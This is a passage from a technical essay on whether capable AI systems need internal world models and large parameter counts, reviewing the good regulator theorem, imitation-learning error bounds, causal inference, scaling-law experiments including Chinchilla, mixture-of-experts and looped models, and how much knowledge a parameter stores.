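Low entropy means the outcome hardly varies. The proof shows that a regulator which chooses at random between actions with different outcomes can always do better. The forum post *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* works through a case with three equally likely states. A regulator that tosses a coin in one of them gets one outcome five times in six and another outcome one time in six, which is an entropy of 0.65 bits. If it always picks the action that leads to the more common outcome, the entropy falls to zero. Conant and Ashby regarded random choice among actions with the same outcome as needless complexity. Without this randomness, the regulator has exactly one action R for each state S, so R = h(S) for some mapping h. They called this mapping a model, and concluded that a brain must form models of its environment to be a successful and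 efficient regulator.

The proof supports a much weaker conclusion than the one stated. The mapping h may be constant, so a thermostat that is always off meets the definition of a good regulator if leaving the heating off gives the same temperature in every kind of weather. So does one that holds a room at 350°F, since the temperature hardly varies. The proof also lets the regulator see the state of the system directly, so a device that merely copies its input could count as a model. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth writes that the original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen on any mathematics paper. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, similarly objects that a related principle from control theory defines an internal model so broadly that the definition covers systems that don't use one.

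Wentworth's essay shows that a regulator that acts optimally must store a model if its memory is limited and its tasks are varied enough. Suppose a worker looks round a warehouse in the morning, may keep only short notes, and learns in the afternoon which item to fetch. One location is enough if the item is always the same, but the notes must cover every item if it could be any of them. In general, a regulator receives information, stores as little of it as possible, and later learns which of many decisions it faces. If the decisions are varied enough and it makes all of them optimally, its memory must be equivalent to the full probability distribution over the system's states, given the information it received.

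*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) repairs the theorem differently. It calls an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once inside it. The paper proves that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from its sensors. This covers animals and robots that seem to manage without a model, but only because the beliefs may be trivial. The beliefs also depend partly on the observer, who chooses which states count as acceptable. The result therefore does little to show that capable agents need rich representations.

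### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a stronger result about prediction. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, and the probability P that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent receives a goal made of up to n steps in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate each P with an error of at most

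√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.2 and the agent achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate is within 0.06 of the true value. For goals of up to 10,001 steps, it is within 0.006.

The proof uses goals that force a choice. For example, a robot might face a sticky door that opens on 20 percent of pushes. An examiner picks a number k, and the robot's first action commits it to one of two outcomes for 100 pushes, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. The robot succeeds if the outcome it chose occurs. The best robot chooses "more than k" for every k up to 19, and "at most k" from 20 onwards. The examiner learns from this switch that the door opens on about 20 percent of pushes. An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong place, but only where the two outcomes are almost equally likely.

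The paper concludes that general agents must learn a world model. It presents this as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it. The paper also proves two limits to its conclusion. An agent that only has to reach goals in the very next step need not contain a model, because such an agent can be built to choose optimally whatever the value of P. Agents also need not learn about rare events. If P is 0.001, the error bound for goals of up to 101 steps is 0.0047, nearly five times P, so a robot could satisfy the theorem and know nothing about an accident that happens once in a thousand attempts.

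A sceptic might object that the examiner comes close to asking for the probability outright, so naturally a robot that answers well must know it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) supports this objection. It extends the theorem to agents that may act at random and cannot see the state, provided δ is below one half. The result holds even in a world where every state looks the same. The ideal agent there makes one informed choice at the start, then wanders at random, and can achieve its goal without noticing. It needs the knowledge because the goals refer to the hidden states. If they referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing how the world works. The conclusion might also fail if the agent had to be quick, since random wandering takes time.

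The result doesn't depend on perfect competence, however. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the model the researchers recovered still became more accurate as the agents learned to reach longer goals. The agents had learned from recordings of random actions, not from their own attempts. The experiment supports the claim that capable agents contain predictive models, but also shows that a system can acquire such a model without a closed loop in training.

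The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain enough information for someone else to reconstruct a model, but not that the agent uses its model to plan.

### Imitation and accumulating errors

A system can choose actions by prediction alone if it predicts what an expert would do and then does that. A language model trained on people's code works this way when it writes the next line as they would. But as in Shen's driving example, the system's own mistakes lead it into situations the experts never encountered.

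Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyse this problem. Suppose an imitator disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert meets, and the task takes T steps. The chance that it has gone wrong at some point is at most Tε, and after that every remaining step may go wrong too, at a cost of up to T. The extra cost is therefore at most

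T × Tε = T²ε

With an error rate of 1 percent and 100 steps, this comes to 100² × 0.01 = 100 mistakes, or one at every step. That is a worst case, and the paper also gives an exact formula for a simpler one, which it credits to Kääriäinen. A predictor has to continue a sequence in which each output depends on the one before. After a mistake it stays on the wrong track until a second mistake happens to put it back. The expected number of wrong outputs is

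T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + ½

At a 1 percent error rate, this gives an average of 0.5 wrong outputs in 10 steps and 28.7 in 100. If someone supplied the correct previous output at every step, the averages would be 0.1 in 10 steps and 1 in 100.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's recordings. Then it acts for itself, and the expert notes what would have been the right action in each situation that the learner reached. The trainers add these corrections to the data, retrain the learner and repeat. The bound then becomes

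uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate across the situations the learners encountered during training, and u is the largest loss, counted in steps, that a single mistake can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a mistake affects only the step on which it occurs, u is 1, and the main term for 100 steps at a 1 percent error rate is 100 × 0.01 = 1 mistake instead of 100. If recovery takes five steps, the main term is about 5. But if a mistake is irreversible, as when a car goes over a cliff, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. A 1 percent error rate may also be harder to reach in the more varied situations that a learner creates for itself.

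*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) narrows the gap by studying imitators that train on fixed recordings with logarithmic loss, which pretraining also uses. This loss depends on the probability the imitator gives to the expert's whole sequence of actions, so a low loss limits errors over the entire task. The upper bound on error grows only linearly with the length of the task if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the imitator uses the same parameters at every step, and some setting of those parameters reproduces the expert exactly. Letting the learner consult the expert during training can't improve this bound without further assumptions. Foster, Block and Misra still think that interaction probably helps in practice, in ways the theory is too coarse to capture.

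Exact reproduction is demanding, and when no setting of the parameters can achieve it, small unavoidable errors may grow with the length of the sequence. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that the data contain enough information to avoid this growth, but that efficient algorithms can reduce it only to a limited extent. According to *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026), fitting a model by maximum likelihood, as pretraining does, can amplify such errors even when the model never has to continue from its own mistakes, so a closed loop would not necessarily correct them.

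Imitation errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous, as steering angles are. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs problems in which the error of a broad class of imitation methods grows exponentially with the length of the task, and longer demonstrations don't help. For example, a deviation that grows by 5 percent a step is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. The case for closed-loop training is therefore stronger for a robot arm than for a system that chooses among a fixed set of tokens.

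### Models that mistake their own actions for evidence

An imitator can also make errors because the people it learned from knew something it doesn't. *Shaking the foundations* (2021), by Pedro Ortega and colleagues, describes agents that treat their own actions as evidence about the task, and calls the resulting errors delusions.

Suppose a model learns from technicians' reports that leave out the test results the technicians had seen. A machine's fault is equally likely to be in the battery or the cable, and the technicians name the right part nine times in ten. The model, which has no test results, writes "battery" by chance. Because that word was good evidence of a battery fault in the reports, the model now gives the battery a probability of 90 percent. If it then orders a new battery, and the technicians' orders were an equally reliable and separate sign of the fault, the probability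 rises to 98.8 percent, even though nobody has looked at the machine.

The error comes from one factor in the calculation. A model that continues text as usual computes

P(fault | action, result) ∝ P(fault) × P(action | fault) × P(result | action, fault)

The middle factor is correct when a technician who knew the test results chose the action. When the model chose it without knowing them, the calculation should omit the factor, and only the result of the action should change the probabilities. In the example, the estimate should stay at 50 percent until the result shows whether the new battery works.

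The paper proposes treating actions as interventions, which reveal something about the task only through their effects. During training, a teacher supplies the correct action for the situation the learner reached, while the observations are those that actually occurred. DAgger collects corrections similarly, though its purpose was to stop errors accumulating. The problem does not arise if the people who produced the data had no relevant information that the model lacks, and the paper suggests that many practical domains would not be much affected. The problem is therefore a reason to be careful about training agents on other people's records, but it does not prove that such training must fail.

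### Observation and intervention

Suppose half the people in a town take a medicine. Of those who take it, 80 percent recover from an illness, and of those who don't, 40 percent do. In one world, the medicine works. In another, it does nothing, but healthier people are more likely to take it. The records are identical in both worlds. If a doctor gave the medicine to everyone, 80 percent would recover in the first world and 60 percent in the second, the same overall rate as before.

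A system that sees only these records can't tell the worlds apart. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) gives the general argument, which goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or something else may cause both, and all three can produce the same observations. To be right in all three cases, a method that used only the observations would have to return different answers from the same input. Neither more parameters nor more records of the same kind would help.

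Thomas uses this result to dispute the idea that large models trained on enough data converge on one shared representation of reality, which could then answer any question. Thomas also argues that theory, not data or scale, now limits progress towards AGI. This broader claim doesn't follow from the result about observation, which applies only when the data contain no interventions and the learner has no other information about causes.

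Text describes many interventions. Medical journals report randomised trials, programmers describe what happened when they changed a line of code, and repair manuals explain which part to replace and what should happen next. A model trained on a report of a randomised trial of the medicine could identify which of the two worlds it was in without treating anyone. Richens and colleagues' agents learned how their environment responds to actions from recordings of random actions taken by something else. So the difference between observing and intervening does not rule out learning about causes from fixed data.

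Recorded interventions help only with questions that somebody has already tested, or with questions similar enough to those. No document records how a newly written program will behave after a particular change, or how a particular patient will respond to a new drug. In such cases someone has to try the change or the drug, and a system that can act and observe the result has an advantage over one that can't.

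How much a system must know about causes also depends on whether its goals or its environment change. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can reach new goals in a familiar environment without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other, provided it can predict them together. If someone alters the environment so that one event no longer produces the other, the agent needs to know which is the cause. Richens and Everitt had earlier proved that an agent that adapts to a sufficiently wide range of such changes must have learned a causal model.

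### Yi Ma's closed-loop programme

Yi Ma and colleagues also begin with compression, but argue that a system must check its own compressed representation. *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence* proposes parsimony as the principle for what to learn and self-consistency for how to learn it. Parsimony means finding the simple structure in complex data. For example, photographs of a face from different angles may contain millions of pixels, but most of the differences between them come from a few quantities, such as the directions of the head and the light.

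The programme measures how well a representation is organised by counting bits. If the columns of Z are the representations of m examples in d dimensions, and ε² is the permitted squared error, the cost of encoding one example is about

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/(mε²)) ZZᵀ)

The aim is to spread out the whole collection, which raises R, while keeping each category compact. Take a two-dimensional representation of cats and dogs, with ε² = 0.02 and a variance of 1 within each category. If cats vary only along one axis and dogs only along the other, encoding an example takes 5.67 bits when the categories are mixed but 3.33 bits within its own category. The difference, 2.34 bits, is the information gained by separating them. If both categories lie along the same axis, both figures are 3.33 bits and the gain is zero.

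Self-consistency requires a loop in which an encoder turns an image into a representation, a decoder turns the representation back into an image, and the encoder then processes that copy. If the second representation differs from the first, the system has lost or distorted something. The two parts play a game in which the encoder learns to make any difference as visible as possible and the decoder learns to remove it. Without this game, the encoder could ignore the differences. An encoder that mapped every image to the same point would be perfectly consistent, but the bit count rules it out because the information gain would be zero.

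According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, this arrangement lets a system correct and improve itself automatically and continuously. The textbook also interprets the layers of common networks, including transformers, as successive steps in compressing data, and derives simpler designs from that interpretation. If this interpretation is right, some of the apparent benefit of large networks comes from a procedure that a smaller, better-designed network could carry out.

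However, this loop is internal and returns the copy to the encoder without any action in the world, so it is open to the same doubt as any other method that learns from fixed data. In the medicine example, the encoder and decoder could be perfectly consistent on the records and still contain nothing that distinguishes the two worlds. Ma and colleagues' mathematics therefore supports feedback on representations, but it doesn't establish that a system must act on its surroundings, which is the claim about closed loops on which the scale view and the joint view differ.

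### Implications for parameter count

None of these results gives the number of parameters that a capable system needs. The theorem about varied goals holds for any architecture and training method. It does imply a minimum amount of memory, since an agent has to store its model. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a complete table of probabilities could have up to 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent entries. But an agent can store rules instead of a table. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but no computer could store a list of all its positions. The minimum therefore depends on how much the agent can compress its model of the environment, and a better representation can reduce the number of parameters it needs.

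The guarantee for imitation from fixed recordings requires a number of demonstrations proportional to the logarithm of the number of possible imitators. A network with N parameters of 16 bits each has up to 2^(16N) settings, so the logarithm is proportional to N. Doubling the parameters therefore doubles the demonstrations required, although a larger network is also more likely to have a setting that reproduces the expert. This favours growing parameters and data together over growing parameters alone. But such guarantees cover the worst case and are usually far too pessimistic for neural networks, so they don't give developers a useful ratio of demonstrations to parameters.

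Kääriäinen's example also allows an exact two-by-two comparison of better prediction and outside correction. Suppose a larger model halves the error rate on each step, and compare a predictor that continues from its own outputs with one that receives the correct previous output every time. The expected numbers of mistakes in 100 steps are:

| Error rate per step | Continues from its own outputs | Receives the correct previous output |
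|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 28.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 percent | 18.6 | 0.5 |

Better prediction removes 10.1 mistakes when there is no correction but only 0.5 when there is, so by this count the two improvements partly substitute for each other. But it removes 35 percent of the mistakes without correction and 50 percent with it, so by proportion they appear to complement each other.

A proof that capable agents must contain a world model also doesn't show how best to produce one. A developer could pretrain a very large network on text, train a smaller one through its own actions in a simulator, or write the rules in by hand, as chess programmers do. All three could satisfy the same theorem while using very different numbers of parameters and amounts of data and compute.

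## Experiments on model size, data and compute

Researchers use experiments to measure how much a language model gains from extra parameters, because mathematics alone does not settle it. In a scaling experiment, they train dozens or hundreds of models from scratch, vary the number of parameters and the amount of text, and record each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. They keep the network design, text source and training procedure as similar as possible. They then fit a formula to the losses and use it to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat.

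What researchers learn from these experiments depends on what they hold fixed. Adding parameters or training text also adds compute, so they find the best use of a given compute budget by holding compute fixed and increasing one while reducing the other.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, an influential early study from OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When text was plentiful, each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent. How the parameters were arranged mattered much less. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

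"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) estimated that the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.73, where C is compute. By that estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. Among scaling experiments, this result comes closest to supporting the view that progress comes mainly from parameter count. But the same study found diminishing returns when either parameters or text stayed fixed while the other grew, and estimated that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much text to avoid a loss in performance.

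Developers mostly made their models larger. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one set of runs, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets. At every budget, loss fell as model size increased, then rose again. Models below the best size were too small, and models above it used up the budget before they had seen enough text. The best model size and the best amount of text both grew roughly in proportion to the square root of compute. Ten times the compute should therefore go to a model with about 3.2 times as many parameters, trained on about 3.2 times as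 much text.

Later work explains most of the disagreement. Kaplan and colleagues left embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, out of their parameter counts, although these make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, simulated the DeepMind study with small models and the same omission, and got an exponent close to Kaplan's. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) adds two more causes: Kaplan's study did not count the computation in the network's last layer, and its training runs began with a warm-up period that was too long for small models. Correcting these errors moves the result towards equal growth of model size and data.

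Hoffmann and colleagues also tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on more than four times as much text, using about the same compute.

| Test (percent correct) | Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Gopher: 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6 | 60.0 |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1 | 54.4 |
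| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 82.3 | 71.6 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 73.2 | 63.6 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8 | 81.8 |

Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effects of model size and data, because Chinchilla also used a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different way of cutting up text. It also trained on more text, which was more likely to include some test material. The comparison covers only one pair of large models. Still, the prediction held even though it came from experiments whose largest fixed compute budget was almost 200 times smaller.

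### A formula with a floor

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one formula, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss due to a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss due to limited text. The fitted constants, with losses in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), are:

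| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Corrected, 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues corrected the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), after recovering 240 of the runs from a published chart by reading each loss from the colour of its dot. The original constants did not fit these data. They also implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute budget, although Chinchilla used 20 and the study's other two methods agreed with 20. The DeepMind team confirmed that they had averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made their fitting program stop too early. The corrected constants give about 20 tokens per parameter. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reread the chart more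 precisely and again found that parameters and text should grow about equally. That original finding held, but its stated precision was wrong by a factor of more than forty.

Suppose a developer keeps Gopher's 300 billion tokens and makes the model ever larger. The corrected formula gives:

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited parameters | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
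| 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| 2.8 trillion | 300 billion | 0.023 | 0.132 | 1.972 |
| 28 trillion | 300 billion | 0.010 | 0.132 | 1.959 |
| Unlimited | 300 billion | 0 | 0.132 | 1.949 |
| 280 billion | 1.1 trillion | 0.050 | 0.082 | 1.950 |

With the training text fixed at 300 billion tokens, the predicted loss can't fall below 1.949 however large the model becomes. A model of Gopher's size would reach almost exactly that loss with 1.1 trillion tokens, at less than four times Gopher's compute. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.974. A model trained on 300 billion tokens would need about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute to match it.

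These figures are rough, because the constant B has a standard error of about 1,293 and the larger models in the table have far more than the 16 billion parameters that the experiments covered. But any formula of this shape has a floor below which the loss cannot fall if only the parameter count grows, and another if only the amount of text grows. With 70 billion parameters and unlimited text, the loss would stop falling at 1.899.

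A developer can also use the formula to work out what to do with twice the compute. The table shows how much the loss would fall.

| Starting point | All on parameters | All on text | Split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.011 | 0.030 | 0.021 |
| Chinchilla | 0.0175 | 0.0168 | 0.0182 |

Gopher was trained on too little text for its size, so more text would help almost three times as much as more parameters. For Chinchilla, an even split between the two is best, though only by a small margin.

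This result is strong evidence against the parameter view of language-model pretraining. A model can outperform one four times its size that was trained with the same compute, and adding parameters without adding text soon achieves little. Parameters still account for about half of the recommended growth, so they still matter.

These results are compatible with the scale view, which never depended on one quantity being enough. Loss fell predictably as parameters and text grew together, so DeepMind could use small models to plan a large one. The loss formula adds a term for parameters to a term for text, so extra parameters lower the loss by the same amount however much text is used. Growing both is best even though neither makes the other more effective, because increasing either one brings diminishing returns. However, these experiments hold methods fixed, so they cannot show that scale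 has mattered more than better methods.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In dense models, the kind discussed so far, every token passes through nearly every parameter. Adding parameters therefore also adds computation per token, which makes it hard to tell which of the two helps. Mixture-of-experts models separate them. These models have many versions of parts of each layer, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. A model with 100 billion parameters might use 10 billion for any one token. Its training compute is then about 6 × 10 billion × D, the same as for a dense model a tenth of its size.

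Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained mixture-of-experts models with different shares of inactive experts. At a fixed training budget, the loss fell steadily as that share rose. The best models had more total parameters but fewer active ones (those used for a given token). *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same pattern at five budgets.

Adding parameters helped more than adding computation per token, but total parameters and data rose together. A model with fewer active parameters uses less compute on each token, so the same compute budget covers more text. The result therefore supports the parameter view less than it first appears to. Abnar and colleagues also found that, for any given share of idle experts, there was a best total size, beyond which the model was trained on too little text.

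Mixture-of-experts designs have made very large total parameter counts practical. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a dense model with a trillion parameters is worth training only with about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. Willison gives a total of 1 trillion parameters for Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model released in 2025 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, released in July 2026.

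The extra parameters in a mixture-of-experts model help some abilities more than others. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two artificial tasks. On the first, memorising a phone book, a mixture-of-experts model matched a dense model with the same total number of parameters while using far less computation. On the second, finding the shortest path through a random network of points, adding experts didn't help, but making a dense model wider did. They also proved that one-layer networks whose experts are too narrow can't solve some problems of this kind, however many experts they have, although a somewhat wider one-layer dense network can.

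A similar division appeared in models trained on 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. At equal total size, mixture-of-experts models roughly matched dense ones on general knowledge but did worse on mathematics and common sense.

Pretraining loss may not show this difference. Among Abnar and colleagues' models with the same loss, those with fewer active parameters did worse at reading comprehension. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that models which sent each token to more experts reasoned better than others with the same loss. Memorisation kept improving with more parameters, but reasoning was best at about 20 training tokens per parameter and got worse with far fewer. Computation per token and data therefore seem to matter more for reasoning than total parameter count.

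### Looped models

Looped models add computation without adding parameters, the reverse of mixture-of-experts models. A token passes through a block of layers, and the result goes back through the same block several times before the model makes its prediction. These passes happen inside the network and change nothing outside it, so looping alone does not give a model a closed loop.

The best-known examples are the two Ouro models from *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025). Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained them on 7.7 trillion tokens, and the finished models use four passes. The paper compares them with several other models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which are about three times as large.

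| Test | Ouro, 1.4 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion | Ouro, 2.6 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

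The smaller Ouro model has about a third of the parameters of the Qwen3 model it was compared with, but it uses more compute per token, since four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take about as much compute as one pass through 5.6 billion. The training data also differ, as Qwen3 learned from 36 trillion tokens, while Ouro's later training concentrated on mathematics, code and worked answers. A model with few parameters can therefore score well, but we can't tell from these results how much of this is due to looping.

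A fair test has to hold compute fixed. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) points out that a model with several passes multiplies its pretraining compute by the number of passes, and that a developer could have spent this compute on a larger ordinary model. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, made the comparison in 116 training runs. Every network performed 20 layers of computation per token, but some reused a block of layers two, four or eight times and so had fewer different parameters. They replaced N in the loss formula with an effective number of parameters:

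effective N = parameters used once + r^0.46 × parameters in the loop

Here r is the number of passes. With four passes, the looped block is equivalent to an ordinary block about 1.9 times its size, but takes four times as much compute to run as it would with one pass. A looped model with 410 million parameters therefore matched an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion. At equal compute, the models with four passes had a loss 0.05 to 0.08 nats higher than ordinary models. Better connections between passes raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.65, so the disadvantage depends partly on design.

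Looping can improve reasoning even though it looks like a poor use of compute when judged by loss alone. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes an experiment by Saunshi and colleagues that compared a 12-layer block applied twice with an ordinary 24-layer network. The looped network was worse at predicting text but better at mathematical reasoning.

In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) at Meta combined looping with a mixture of experts. They trained a looped model with 1.3 billion parameters and an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with 2.9 billion, using equal training compute. With four passes, the looped model scored 41.5 percent on GSM8K, compared with 42.9 for the ordinary model, and 31.5 on BBH, compared with 29.8. It scored 27.1 on TriviaQA, compared with 39.8, and its average over 14 tests was 3.5 points lower. It also used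 about 50 percent more computation per token when answering.

Looping can't replace parameters indefinitely. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, each pass added less than the one before, and a formula with an upper limit predicted the results of 16 passes better than formulas without one. Adding experts raised that limit, perhaps because a token can be sent to different experts on each pass. Most of these controlled studies used small models. *Parcae* (2026) fits its own scaling laws for looping but leaves open whether those laws hold at large scale. The most extreme claims for small looped networks concern puzzles. According to *Looped Actor* (2026), some have beaten leading reasoning models on the ARC-AGI test with less than 0.01 percent of the parameters.

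### How many facts a parameter can store

Looping helped least with factual knowledge, where the case for parameter count is strongest. A fact such as the year a museum opened can't be deduced from other facts, so a model without outside help has to store it. If the year could be any of 500, storing it takes about 9 bits.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured how much knowledge models can store by training them on artificial collections of facts. The limit was about 2 bits per parameter, so storing the year something opened would take four or five parameters. By this estimate, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

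Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model could predict them only by memorising them. As the dataset grew, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. If GPT-3 had the same limits, it could store between 44 and 79 gigabytes of information in parameters that occupy 350 gigabytes.

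The constant isn't universal. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar test on another family of small transformers and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter, though capacity still grew roughly in proportion to parameter count. Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per parameter, but that looped models were better at combining stored facts. This fits the pattern in Chen and colleagues' scores.

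In practice, larger models also know a greater number of obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on facts such as the founding years of little-known institutions and the specialities of little-cited computer scientists. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91 percent of the variation. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67 percent of the variation and active parameters for 41 percent. Newer models did not know detectably more than older models of the same size, even though small models have become much better at reasoning.

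The true link with model size is probably somewhat weaker than these figures suggest. Li discarded any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which makes that link look stronger. Larger models also tend to have been trained on more text, and Li didn't control for that.

Capacity sets only an upper limit on how many facts a model knows. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but answered more TriviaQA questions correctly, presumably because its training data contained more of the facts or repeated them more often. Knowing more facts also does not make a model reliable. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored better than larger Kimi K2 models on an index that penalises wrong answers, because it made up fewer answers. A system can also look facts up. On Natural Questions, a test built from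 real search queries, Chinchilla answered at most 35.5 percent of questions correctly from memory, while the best system that could consult documents reached 54.4 percent.

### What loss curves leave out

Scaling experiments measure loss on a fixed body of text, and the model receives the correct preceding tokens at every step. The loss therefore doesn't measure the errors that accumulate when a model continues from its own output, as in Kääriäinen's example. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how well they recover from their own mistakes.

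Pretraining also has no closed loop, and its only feedback is the correction after each token. In terms of the two-by-two test, these experiments compare small and large models without reward or action, but don't test the same models with reward and action. Loss could fall smoothly with size whether feedback and action bring large gains at every size, gains only in large models, or no gains.

Zhu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on Ouro after training the models on 8.3 million worked examples, and saw no significant improvement. Their software for generating answers quickly could not handle a varying number of passes, and they suspect that such small models had little left to gain. This one attempt is weak evidence about whether looping and feedback work well together.

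Even a model that reached the lowest possible loss, E, could not answer a question about causes if its training text leaves the answer open, as the records do in the medicine example.

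## Experiments that change training or use at fixed size

Scaling experiments change a model's size and keep the training method fixed. Other experiments keep the number of parameters the same, or compare a small system with a large one, and change what the system predicts, what feedback it receives or how it works after training. A large gain at constant size shows that parameter count is not the whole explanation, although the data or the compute usually changes as well.

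### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to a falling apple. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict orbits also learns this law.

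A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained to predict the next positions of stars and planets, using 20 billion tokens from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in new solar systems (an R² above 0.9999). A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was roughly a thousandth of that of a rule that assumes the planet stays where it is.

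The researchers then gave the model the true gravitational force at 1 percent of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, trained it briefly on these examples and asked for the forces at the remaining points. A network that already encoded masses and distances should need few examples, because the force follows directly from them:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The model predicted forces poorly. In a larger test on 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fit the model's answers. For one sample of answers it returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which omits distance, and for each of the other four samples it returned a different formula. When a simple statistical method was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times, so the task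 was feasible.

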